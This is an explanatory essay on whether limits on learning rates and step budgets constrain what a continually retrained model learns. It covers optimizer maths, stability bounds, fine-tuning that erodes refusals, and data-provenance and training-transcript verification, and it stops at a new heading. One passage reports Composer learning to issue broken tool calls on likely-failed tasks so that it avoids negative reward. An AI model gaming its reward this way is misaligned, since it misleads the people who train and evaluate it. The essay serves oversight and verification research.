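# Why fixed hyperparameters do not fix what a learning system learns

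## What a training update depends on

A machine learning model can keep learning after release. The operator, the company that runs the model, records how users respond to its outputs, trains it further on that record and puts the new version into service. Each round can change how the model behaves, so people who rely on it have reason to ask for limits. A contract can easily set limits on hyperparameters, the numerical settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as how large each adjustment to the model may be and how many adjustments the operator may make. Whether those limits also restrict what the model learns depends on what else goes into an adjustment.

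### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in this arithmetic that training can change. Composer 2, a model for writing and editing software, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

A training program runs a network on examples and scores each output with a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases and the others stay fixed. Moving every weight against its gradient lowers the loss on those examples if the move is small enough.

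Averaging the gradient over all the data before every step would take too much computation, so the program averages it over a small group of examples, called a batch. Each batch gives one step, or update. The learning rate, written $\eta$, scales the size of the step, and a step budget is the maximum number of steps that a plan or promise allows. From time to time the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which the operator can serve to users or train further. Fine-tuning is training that starts from a checkpoint instead of random weights, usually on narrower data. Cursor made Composer 2 through further training on a very large scale. It took an openly published model, Kimi K2.5, trained it on a mix of mostly code, and then trained it again on simulated programming tasks.

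The simplest update rule is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ is the gradient averaged over the current batch and computed at the current weights, and the arrow means the right-hand side replaces the left.

One weight is enough to watch the rule work. Let $w$ start at 0, let the learning rate be 0.1, and allow two steps with one example in each batch. Example A has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$ and has the gradient $w-1$. Example B has the loss $\tfrac52(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-1$ and has the gradient $5(w+1)$. So A pulls the weight up towards 1 and B pulls it down towards −1, five times as hard at the same distance. With A first and B second:

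| Step | Example | $w$ before | Gradient | $w$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 2 | B | 0.1 | 5 × (0.1 + 1) = 5.5 | 0.1 − 0.1 × 5.5 = −0.45 |

The program trained on both examples, but the loss on A rose from 0.5 to about 1.05, while the loss on B fell from 2.5 to about 0.76. Each update also depends on the weight that earlier updates produced. B's gradient was 5.5 instead of the 5 it would have been at the starting weight, because the step on A had already moved the weight.

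### Optimizers with a memory

Plain SGD keeps nothing of a gradient once it has used it. Other optimizers (the general name for update rules) do keep something. SGD with momentum keeps a velocity $v$, which starts at zero:

$$v \leftarrow \mu v - \eta g, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

The momentum coefficient $\mu$, with $0 \le \mu < 1$, is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step. With $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient's contribution to the velocity falls to nine tenths of its original size after one step and about a third after ten. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues found in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013) that momentum on a slowly increasing schedule, combined with well-designed random starting weights, could train deep networks to a level that only a more elaborate method had reached before. Both were crucial, and the learning rate does not determine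 the starting weights.

Software libraries do not all implement momentum in the same way. Lin, in lecture slides from National Taiwan University, sets the rule above beside the one in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks:

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta v$$

If the velocity starts at zero, the two rules produce the same weights as long as $\eta$ stays constant, but they can differ once it changes. If $\eta$ is cut from 0.1 to 0.01 mid-run, the stored velocity under the first rule already includes the old factor of 0.1, so the cut does not reduce the contribution of earlier gradients. Under the PyTorch rule, the new 0.01 multiplies old and new gradients alike, making the contribution of earlier gradients ten times smaller. PyTorch's documentation says that its version "subtly differs" from that of Sutskever and colleagues. In a forum thread, *SGD with momentum*,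 one contributor recalls a talk by a team that moved a network from one framework to another and spent weeks, on and off, working out why it trained badly with identical settings. The momentum formulas turned out to differ. The anecdote is second-hand, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight. Cursor used it for Composer 2's training on programming tasks, and for the earlier stage used AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (a setting known as weight decay). Adam's rule is:

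$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat s}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat m = \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat s = \frac{s}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

The first moment $m$ is a running average of past gradients, and the second moment $s$ is a running average of their squares. Kingma and Ba write the second moment as $v$, but here $v$ is already the velocity. Both moments start at zero, and all operations apply to each weight separately. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. The step number $t$ starts at 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. With those values, $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $s$ roughly the last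 thousand.

The divisions that produce $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ correct for $m$ and $s$ starting at zero. After one step $m$ is only $0.1g$ and $s$ only $0.001g^2$, and dividing by 0.1 and 0.001 restores $g$ and $g^2$. The ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat s}$ is then $g/|g|$, or $\pm 1$. So on Adam's first step each weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whether its gradient is 1 or 1,000, and the gradient determines only the direction. Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant also leaves later steps unchanged, because the constant cancels in the ratio. Kingma and Ba conclude that $\eta$ approximately bounds how far a weight can move in one step. A step can still exceed $\eta$. With the default settings, a weight whose gradient has been zero for a long time moves by about $3.2\eta$ when the gradient becomes nonzero.

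How much a promise about learning rates guarantees depends on the optimizer. Under Adam, $\eta$ roughly caps how far each weight can move in one step. Under plain SGD, $\eta$ multiplies whatever gradient the data produce, which is how a learning rate of 0.1 moved the weight in the table by 0.55 in a single step.

### The five inputs

To continue a run exactly, a program needs the complete training state, which consists of the weights, any optimizer state and, if the update uses it, the step counter. For plain SGD, this is just the weights. Momentum adds a velocity, while Adam and AdamW add two averages and the step counter $t$, which they use in their corrections. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) describes training as a fixed map from a complete state and the next data to a new complete state. Adam's two averages are each as large as the set of weights, so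 a checkpoint that contains only weights omits about two thirds of the numbers in the training state. Such a checkpoint is enough to serve users, but an operator who resumes training from it with fresh averages starts a different run.

With the hyperparameters and the random choices written out as well, one update is a function of five inputs:

$$(w', o') = U(w,\, o,\, B,\, h,\, r)$$

1. $w$, the current weights.
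2. $o$, the optimizer state, with the step counter included.
3. $B$, the next batch: which examples it contains, and the label or score attached to each.
4. $h$, the hyperparameters: learning rate, batch size, number of steps, weight decay, $\mu$ or the two $\beta$s.
5. $r$, the random choices. A shuffling routine picks the order of the data, and some networks switch off a random part of themselves at each step. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scores for its own attempts, the attempts themselves are random draws. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes choices of this kind.

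The outputs $w'$ and $o'$ are the new weights and optimizer state, which become inputs to the next update.

A promise to keep the hyperparameters within limits covers only $h$, one of the five inputs. For the run in the table, the promise would be "learning rate 0.1, two steps". Any run of two steps at that rate satisfies it, from any starting weight and on any two examples.

Even $h$ is less definite than it looks. According to the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), engineers should raise the learning rate when they make the batch much larger, so a value of $\eta$ is hard to interpret without the batch size. The meaning of "hyperparameters" also varies. Cursor uses the word for two constants in a scoring formula that penalises Composer 2 for long-winded work, and those constants affect what the model is rewarded for. If an operator promises fixed hyperparameters without listing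 them, it is unclear whether the promise covers constants like these.

The update also depends on $U$ itself, the software that computes it. The two momentum rules, for example, are different functions with the same name. Cursor reports a starker case involving a division routine, which a list of hyperparameters would not normally include. In one low-precision number format, replacing exact division with a faster approximation made training break down after roughly a hundred steps.

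### A model that retrained on its users' keystrokes

Cursor also followed this pattern with Tab, a feature of its code editor that predicted a programmer's next edit and showed it as a suggestion, which the programmer could accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company retrained the deployed model using data on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would handle about 25 to 33 million requests at that rate.

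The training method attached a reward to each thing the model did. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earned 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one quarter. A model that maximizes this reward therefore stays silent when it is less sure than that. The update multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of what the model did. An accepted suggestion pushes the weights towards making that suggestion more likely, and a rejected one pushes them the other way at a third of the strength. One keypress by one user sets the sign of that example's contribution, at whatever learning rate the operator has chosen.

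By the company's own figures, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The post does not include a learning rate or a limit on the number of steps.

This method's formula is valid only for suggestions that the current model made, so after each update the company had to deploy the new model and collect new responses from users. The next batch of data therefore depends on the current weights, because they produce the suggestions that millions of people respond to. The operator cannot list that batch in advance, but it can state a rule for what may enter it. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, for example, the company does not train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode. The company can still choose which of the remaining data to train on.

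*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Composer works partly by issuing tool calls, commands that read a file or run a program, and the pipeline at first threw out examples with an invalid call. The model learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them against the model. The fix changed the contents of $B$, and Jackson and colleagues mention no change to the learning rate.

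### Promising limits to outsiders

Jackson and colleagues also concede that, before testing, an updated version may be "worse than the previous one in unexpected ways". The company tests for this itself before it deploys a checkpoint, so outsiders have to trust the result or ask for a commitment.

An adaptation commitment is a promise to outsiders that limits how a deployed model may be trained further. The term has no settled meaning in the literature. A business customer might ask for such a promise after testing a model and building a product on it, because its tests apply only to the weights it tested, and the operator may replace those the same day. A regulator that has approved a model needs a way to decide whether the changed model is still the one it approved.

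*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers rules on training that a state might impose on companies within its borders, and rules that states might agree among themselves and check each other's compliance with. The proposal covers very large training runs on specialised chips and explicitly excludes small ones, so it applies only partly to the routine updating of a deployed model. Shavit's observation that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware, and differ at most in the code and the data, applies well to such updates. Shavit also lists properties of the data, properties of the hyperparameters and the finished model's test performance as separate things an inspector might want to establish. People who want an adaptation commitment to be substantive disagree about which of these it should fix.

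One view is that the operator should commit to hyperparameters, above all a learning rate and a limit on training steps, because a few small numbers can restrict how far training moves the weights regardless of the data. A second view is that the operator should fix or record the data and the whole run in a training transcript that would let someone else repeat it, because the same hyperparameters can produce very different models. A third view is that the operator should commit to a result by setting an acceptance test that every updated model must pass before it replaces the old one, because outsiders care about what the model does, not how it was trained.

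## The case for fixing the learning rate and the number of steps

An operator can state a learning rate and a step budget today, even though it cannot list next week's user responses and may have good privacy reasons not to show last week's. Under the right conditions, those two numbers restrict the finished model whatever the data are.

### How far the weights can move

Displacement is the distance between the weights before and after training. It is usually measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.

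Suppose the operator uses plain SGD and clips the gradients. Whenever the norm of a batch's gradient exceeds a threshold $C$, the program shrinks the gradient to norm $C$ and keeps its direction. With learning rate $\eta_t$, step $t$ then moves the weights by at most $\eta_t C$. A sequence of steps cannot end further from its start than the sum of the steps' lengths, so after $T$ steps

$$\|w_T - w_0\| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \|g_t\| \;\le\; C\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t .$$

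The right-hand side does not depend on the data, their order or the seed. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove the one-step version for any loss whose gradient norm never exceeds a fixed limit, and point out that clipping enforces such a limit. In the earlier example with one weight, a threshold of 1 would have cut the second gradient from 5.5 to 1, and the weight would have finished at 0 instead of −0.45. The cap for those two steps is 0.2.

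Momentum raises the cap because each gradient keeps contributing to later steps. If the velocity starts at zero, a gradient's total contribution is at most $1/(1-\mu)$ times its initial contribution, so with $\mu = 0.9$ the cap is ten times larger. A guarantee of this kind therefore has to include $C$ and $\mu$.

Adam needs no clipping, because $\eta$ already roughly caps each weight's step. When a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size, the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat s}$ is close to $\pm1$ and the weight moves about $\eta$ per step. When the sign keeps flipping, positive and negative gradients partly cancel in $m$ and the weight moves less. The worst case takes a little more work. Once the bias correction has faded, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the two averages for one weight are

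$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\sum_{k\ge0}\beta_1^k\, g_{t-k}, \qquad s_t = (1-\beta_2)\sum_{k\ge0}\beta_2^k\, g_{t-k}^2 .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Splitting $\beta_1^k g_{t-k}$ into the factors $\beta_1^k\beta_2^{-k/2}$ and $\beta_2^{k/2}g_{t-k}$ gives

$$|m_t| \;\le\; (1-\beta_1)\sqrt{\sum_{k\ge0}\left(\frac{\beta_1^2}{\beta_2}\right)^{k}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k\ge0}\beta_2^k\, g_{t-k}^2}\,.$$

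The first sum is a geometric series, which converges as long as $\beta_1^2 < \beta_2$. The second is $s_t/(1-\beta_2)$. Hence

$$\frac{|m_t|}{\sqrt{s_t}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2}} \;\approx\; 7.3$$

for $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. If the averages start at zero, the bias correction only lowers this cap early in the run. To reach it, a weight's gradient has to grow by a factor of $\beta_2/\beta_1 = 1.11$ at every step. Over 1,000 steps that would be growth by a factor of about $10^{45}$, so no weight keeps moving at $7.3\eta$ for long.

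Suppose Adam trains a network of a billion weights for 1,000 steps at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.00001. A weight that moves by $\eta$ in the same direction at every step ends 0.01 from where it started. If every weight does this, the norm of the whole displacement is $\sqrt{10^9}\times0.01$, or about 316. The Cauchy–Schwarz cap is higher, at 0.073 per weight and about 2,300 for the whole network. Real runs should stay well below these figures, because gradients change sign.

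Under plain SGD with $C=1$, the same learning rate and number of steps allow a displacement of at most 0.01 for all the weights together. The limits for the two optimizers differ by a factor of more than 30,000, so the guarantee has to specify the optimizer.

### Swapping one training example

The displacement cap is the same for every dataset. Hardt and colleagues prove a finer result about datasets that differ in only one example. They call a training algorithm $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if swapping any one of its $n$ training examples changes the expected loss on any given example by at most $\varepsilon$. The expectation is an average over the algorithm's random choices, so the losses from two individual runs can differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

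Their theorem for plain SGD, with one example per step, assumes three things about the loss on each example:

- It is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
- It is $L$-Lipschitz: the norm of its gradient never exceeds $L$.
- It is $K$-smooth: moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $K$ times that distance.

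If no learning rate exceeds $2/K$, then

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t .$$

The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on datasets that differ in one example. On most steps, both runs draw an example that the datasets share, and convexity and the limit on the learning rate keep the step from moving the two sets of weights further apart. With probability $1/n$, they draw the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_t L$, so the gap grows by at most $2\eta_t L$. The expected gap therefore grows by at most $2\eta_t L/n$ per step, and the losses of the two runs differ by at most $L$ times the gap.

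With $L=1$, a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, the bound is $2\times10/10{,}000 = 0.002$. This is real reassurance for a customer worried that one malicious user might slip an example into the training data, and it comes from the hyperparameters and dataset size alone.

The bound is too loose to be useful when the whole dataset changes. Replacing $k$ examples multiplies it by $k$, so 100 swaps can change the expected loss by up to 0.2, and 10,000 swaps by up to 20. At 10,000 swaps, $k$ equals $n$, and the bound becomes $2L^2\sum\eta_t$. The displacement cap gives the same figure for two runs that each move a distance of 10 in opposite directions. Hardt and colleagues wanted to explain why briefly trained models do about as well on new examples as on their training examples, which requires considering only one swap. But an operator that collects fresh responses after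 every update replaces the whole dataset each round.

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the convex bound does not apply to them. Hardt and colleagues have a second theorem for non-convex losses between 0 and 1, which requires the learning rate at step $t$ to be at most $c/t$. A constant rate of 0.01 over 1,000 steps qualifies with $c=10$. If $K=1$ and the other numbers stay as they were, the bound is about 0.08, roughly forty times the convex one. An argument that ignores the learning rate gives a bound almost as good. The chance of drawing the swapped example in 1,000 draws from 10,000 examples is at most one in ten, so the expected change in a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 0.1. Both theorems cover SGD without momentum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) claims stability for SGD with momentum too.

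### Settings and refusals

Since the theorems fit neural networks badly, the view also needs evidence from practice, and *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) provides some. Language models, networks that produce text, often learn to refuse harmful requests before release. Earlier researchers had found that further training on harmless data could undo part of this, and many concluded that preventing the loss required extra safety data. Kim and colleagues suspected that the loss came from the training settings.

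They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model with seven billion weights, on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They started from the settings of an earlier study, with a learning rate of 0.00002, and then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the number of batches whose gradients the program combines before each update. They put 520 harmful requests to each resulting model and counted a response as unsafe if it contained none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". They also used MT-Bench, on which a second language model grades answers for usefulness from 1 to 10. The same comparison on other data and other models went as follows:

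| Model | Fine-tuning data | Unsafe responses, default settings | Unsafe responses, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca (about 50,000 instructions) | 18.46% | 8.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3-3B | Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the usefulness score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. The list of phrases is a crude measure of safety (a response that contains "Hello!" counts as safe), but scores from a language model used as a judge changed in the same direction. Results on other tests were less favorable. After training on Dolly, the Llama model with the best settings still gave harmful answers to 48.85% of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 57.50% with the default settings, and it did slightly worse on a test of toxic language.

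Kim and colleagues explain the results by how far fine-tuning moves the weights. The model keeps refusing while its weights stay within a region around their original values, which they call a "safety basin" after earlier work. Large learning rates and small batches move the weights out of this region. In their experiments, the share of unsafe responses rose with the distance between the old and new weights. They also tried keeping a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, which keeps the final weights closer to the original ones. This reduced the Dolly figure to 2.70% with hardly any loss of usefulness. If their explanation is right, limiting how far the weights can move protects the model's refusals, which matter to outsiders.

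The experiments support limiting the learning rate much more than limiting the number of steps. Kim and colleagues gave the slower settings extra passes over the data so that a low learning rate would not simply mean less learning, and the safer runs were therefore not necessarily the shorter ones. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of unsafe responses stayed high however many passes the model made, while at a lower rate it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%. A sensible promise would cap the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the quantity in the displacement bound, and let the operator take many small steps or a few larger ones.

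Other researchers doubt that settings are the root of the problem. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the gradient that would preserve refusals with the gradient for the new task, finds that they conflict, and concludes that this conflict is why fine-tuning compromises safety. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that the trade-off between safety and capability has fundamental limits, and they study how the similarity of the datasets affects it. This view is partly compatible with the case for better settings. A trade-off limits the best results an operator can achieve, but the default Dolly run evidently fell short of that limit, since better settings improved both refusals and usefulness. Once an operator has found good settings, any further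 gain may have to come from the data.

### Choosing the settings once

An operator might object that it cannot promise to keep its settings fixed for years, because new data may call for different settings. Researchers in continual learning, who train models on a sequence of tasks with little access to earlier data, disagree about this. Their usual practice was to try many settings on the whole sequence and keep the best. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) objects that this breaks the field's rule that a model may visit each task only once and in order. A real operator has to choose settings without seeing future data, and can then either keep them or search again for each task.

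Semola, Hurtado and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios*, argue for repeating the hyperparameter search as new tasks arrive. They hypothesize that constant settings are ineffective when the data keep changing, and they cite earlier studies in which adjusting the settings for each task improved performance. But trying 30 combinations of settings on each of 10 tasks takes 300 trials, compared with 30 for a single search at the start. They therefore propose searching fully on the first few tasks, working out which hyperparameters account for most of the variation in performance, and afterwards retuning only those. They expect a single search on the first task to need the least computation but perform worst.

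Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, tested that expectation and did not confirm it. They compared five ways of choosing settings, including three that retune for every task, across five continual learning methods and four collections of images. None was consistently best. Settings chosen on the first task alone gave an average accuracy 0.39 to 0.91 percentage points lower than settings chosen using the whole sequence, depending on the type of test. The settings themselves mattered a good deal. For the method they examined most closely, only a few combinations came near the best accuracy. Some individual gaps were also larger than the averages. On one collection, that method scored 46.07% with first-task settings and 51.87% with whole-sequence settings.

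This suggests that an operator would lose little by committing to fixed hyperparameters. But each sequence of tasks came from a single collection of images, and Lee and colleagues warn that the method fails when the first task is a poor guide to later ones. They call for more realistic tests. The method could well fail for a deployed model whose users move on to different work. If the operator promised upper limits instead of exact values, it could still retune below them.

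### One third of the original training compute

European regulators already use a related limit. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, but does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give an indicative criterion. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of $10^{25}$ operations for models in the Act's "systemic risk" class and one third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

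The European Commission wants to cover only modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it expects a modification of this size to do so. It adds that so much training probably involves a lot of new data, which matters for the Act's rules on copyright and on summaries of training content. It also says that the original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee the change in risk. The threshold is relative because compute is typically proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples. If the threshold were fixed, those modifying large models would reach it with much less data than those modifying small ones.

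The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but companies can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that its approach may change. The guidelines are not binding. In April 2026 the Commission's Q&A page still gave the threshold as one third. According to the page, a modifier who exceeds it needs to document only the changes and the new training data.

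For a given model, compute depends on the number of examples processed in training, which is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps. The criterion is therefore close to a step budget and does not depend on the learning rate. An operator could raise the learning rate tenfold, which would also raise the cap on displacement tenfold, without using more compute.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction. The model then gave unsafe responses to 45.77% of the harmful requests when trained with the default settings, and to none when trained with the best settings. Either way, the training used a negligible share of the original compute, far below the threshold. This is evidence against using compute to measure change, and it supports promises that include the learning rate.

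### The same distance in different directions

All these limits restrict how much a model changes, but none of them determines which behaviour changes. In the one-weight example, suppose an operator promises to take two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with gradients clipped to 1. The operator can keep this promise by training twice on either example A or example B. Training on A moves the weight from 0 to 0.19 and lowers the loss on A from 0.5 to about 0.33, while training on B moves the weight from 0 to −0.2 and raises the loss on A to 0.72.

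The same holds with a billion weights. Let $b(w)$ be the probability that the model refuses some harmful request, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights. For small changes,

$$b(w+\Delta) - b(w) \;\approx\; \nabla b(w)\cdot\Delta ,$$

where $\nabla b$ is the gradient of $b$. If outsiders know only that $\|\Delta\|\le R$, the right-hand side can be anything from $-R\|\nabla b\|$ to $R\|\nabla b\|$. The promise limits the size of the change, provided someone knows how sensitive the model is, and leaves its sign open.

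Experiments with language models support this. *AsFT*, a proposal for safer fine-tuning, defines a direction as the difference in weights between a model with safety training and one without it. Moving the weights along that direction preserved refusals, while moving them at right angles to it could quickly destroy the refusals. In the work of Kim and colleagues, the data affected safety at least as much as the settings did. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of ordinary instructions, left the model with no unsafe responses. A similar number of examples from Dolly, apparently at the same default settings, led to 15.96% unsafe responses.

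A defender of the view could reply that the limits should be tight enough to keep any behaviour from changing much. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they would have to be very tight, because adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to every weight eliminated the refusals while usefulness declined only slowly. The limits promised in the worked example for Adam would let each weight move by 0.01 or more. Unlike a model with random noise added, a trained model may move that far and keep its refusals, as long as the data move the weights in the right direction. But an operator that wants its updates to teach the model something has to let the weights move, and a limit on distance allows the same movement when the data teach the model to stop refusing.

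## The case for recording the data and the whole run

Whatever limit is set on how far training can move a model, one dataset can strengthen the model's refusals and another can remove them. People who want a commitment to cover the data therefore think it means something only if it names the data. In a stronger form of this view, it must also name everything else someone would need to repeat the run.

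In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, says that in general nobody can reliably infer from a network's weights what happened during training. Testing the finished model is also unlikely to expose the effect of specially crafted training examples, because a network accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

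A promise about hyperparameters has the same problem. It specifies a learning rate and a number of steps, but outsiders see only the result of the run. They can tell that the operator broke the promise if the weights moved further than the promised limits allow. But even if the weights moved less, the operator may have taken ten times the promised number of steps, because steps in different directions partly cancel. Berghoff points out that a verifier cannot confirm the number of steps between two checkpoints without repeating them, so an operator could report an ordinary number and hide many more steps on harmful data. If this is right, even someone who cares only about the step budget needs a record of the run.

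Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) also argue, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, that an auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests, for instance by checking whether the data included texts on writing cyberattacks or lacked examples meant to make the model safer.

### Hashes, signatures and summaries

A data provenance control is any measure that fixes or documents which data entered training and where they came from. The simplest is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and it is infeasible to find two different files that produce the same string. The operator publishes the hash of its dataset before training, and an inspector who later receives the dataset computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the data have not changed since publication. A match does not show that the data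 are harmless, that the operator trained on them, or that it used no other data.

With a single hash, the operator has to show an inspector the whole dataset or nothing. A hash tree lets it show one batch at a time. Take four batches, $B_1$ to $B_4$, and write $H$ for the hash function and a comma for joining two strings:

$$a_i = H(B_i), \qquad p = H(a_1, a_2), \qquad q = H(a_3, a_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(p, q)$$

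The operator publishes only the root. To open $B_3$, the operator gives the inspector $B_3$, $a_4$ and $p$. The inspector computes $a_3$ from $B_3$, then $q$ from $a_3$ and $a_4$, then the root from $p$ and $q$, and compares the result with the published root. For about a million batches ($2^{20}$), the inspector needs 20 hashes like $a_4$ and $p$ in addition to the batch, a total of 640 bytes.

Berghoff proposes a tree that contains a hash of every training example, the list of examples used in each step, the network structure, the loss function, the optimizer, the seeds, the hyperparameters, and the checkpoints. The operator signs the root, and the verifier chooses which stretches of training to open. The hashes of the other stretches reveal nothing about the data behind them, which protects the operator's intellectual property. But an outsider could guess the content of a short record,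 such as a one-word suggestion and a rejection, and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the operator should add a secret random number to each record before hashing.

A statement of origin records who supplied the data, under what licence and how the operator processed them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) puts these details in a manifest and binds it to the data with a hash tree. The manifest also records how many examples from each source the operator has used, so a policy can set quotas. A digital signature on a statement proves who made it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have lied or been mistaken.

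A signature from an independent supplier is worth more than one from the operator. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust that would license training data to commercial developers and check that participating developers used no other data. The proposal is meant for large general-purpose models. When a model learns from its own users, the operator collects the data, so no outside supplier can vouch for them.

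Public summaries require the least from the operator. They describe the data in general terms, as the AI Act's summaries of training content do, and anyone can read them. But readers cannot check a summary against data that the operator keeps private, and very different datasets can fit the same description. For example, "about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers" would describe both Dolly and the ORCA examples, which had very different effects on refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

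Someone therefore still has to judge the data, even with all these controls. Berghoff makes this point about hash trees and adds that, in 2020, automatic methods for finding maliciously crafted examples were not yet reliable against sophisticated attacks.

### The training transcript

A more demanding promise covers the run as well as the data. Shavit defines a training transcript as

$$\mathbb{T} = \{\mathbb{M}, \mathbb{D}, \mathbb{W}\}$$

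- $\mathbb{M}$ contains the hyperparameters, the loss function, the seed and whatever else someone needs to reproduce the run.
- $\mathbb{D}$ is the sequence of training batches, in order.
- $\mathbb{W}$ is a series of checkpoints saved during the run, with the optimizer state if the optimizer has one.

These parts supply all five inputs of the update function $U$. The checkpoints give the weights $w$ and the optimizer state $o$, $\mathbb{D}$ gives each batch $B$, and $\mathbb{M}$ gives the hyperparameters $h$ and the random choices $r$. Choi and colleagues also ask for the training code, which covers $U$. Shavit describes the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of $\mathbb{M}$ and $\mathbb{D}$. This is the main attraction of the approach, because it lets someone with the transcript work out what the run should have produced.

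An operator could falsify a training transcript, so someone has to check it. Shavit calls this task Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The verifier should accept the original transcript, or one very close to it, and reject any other, using far less computation than the original training. This should hold even if the operator uses more computing power to produce a false transcript than it used for the run. Shavit left this as an open problem, but suggested that the operator commit to the hyperparameters and batches by logging their hash before training, when it does not yet know what weights the run will produce and so cannot tailor the record to them.

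Shavit would also require each large run to start from random weights that a public generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. An operator that updates a deployed model has to start from existing weights, so it needs a different rule, such as requiring the first checkpoint to match the published hash of the deployed version. Each update's record would then start where the previous one ended, and outsiders would know from any gap that some training went unrecorded.

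Transcripts take up a lot of storage, and so do checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of Composer 2 takes up about 2 terabytes. Saving one every five hours would add about 10 terabytes a day, not counting the optimizer state or the intermediate checkpoints within each update.

### Repeating parts of the run

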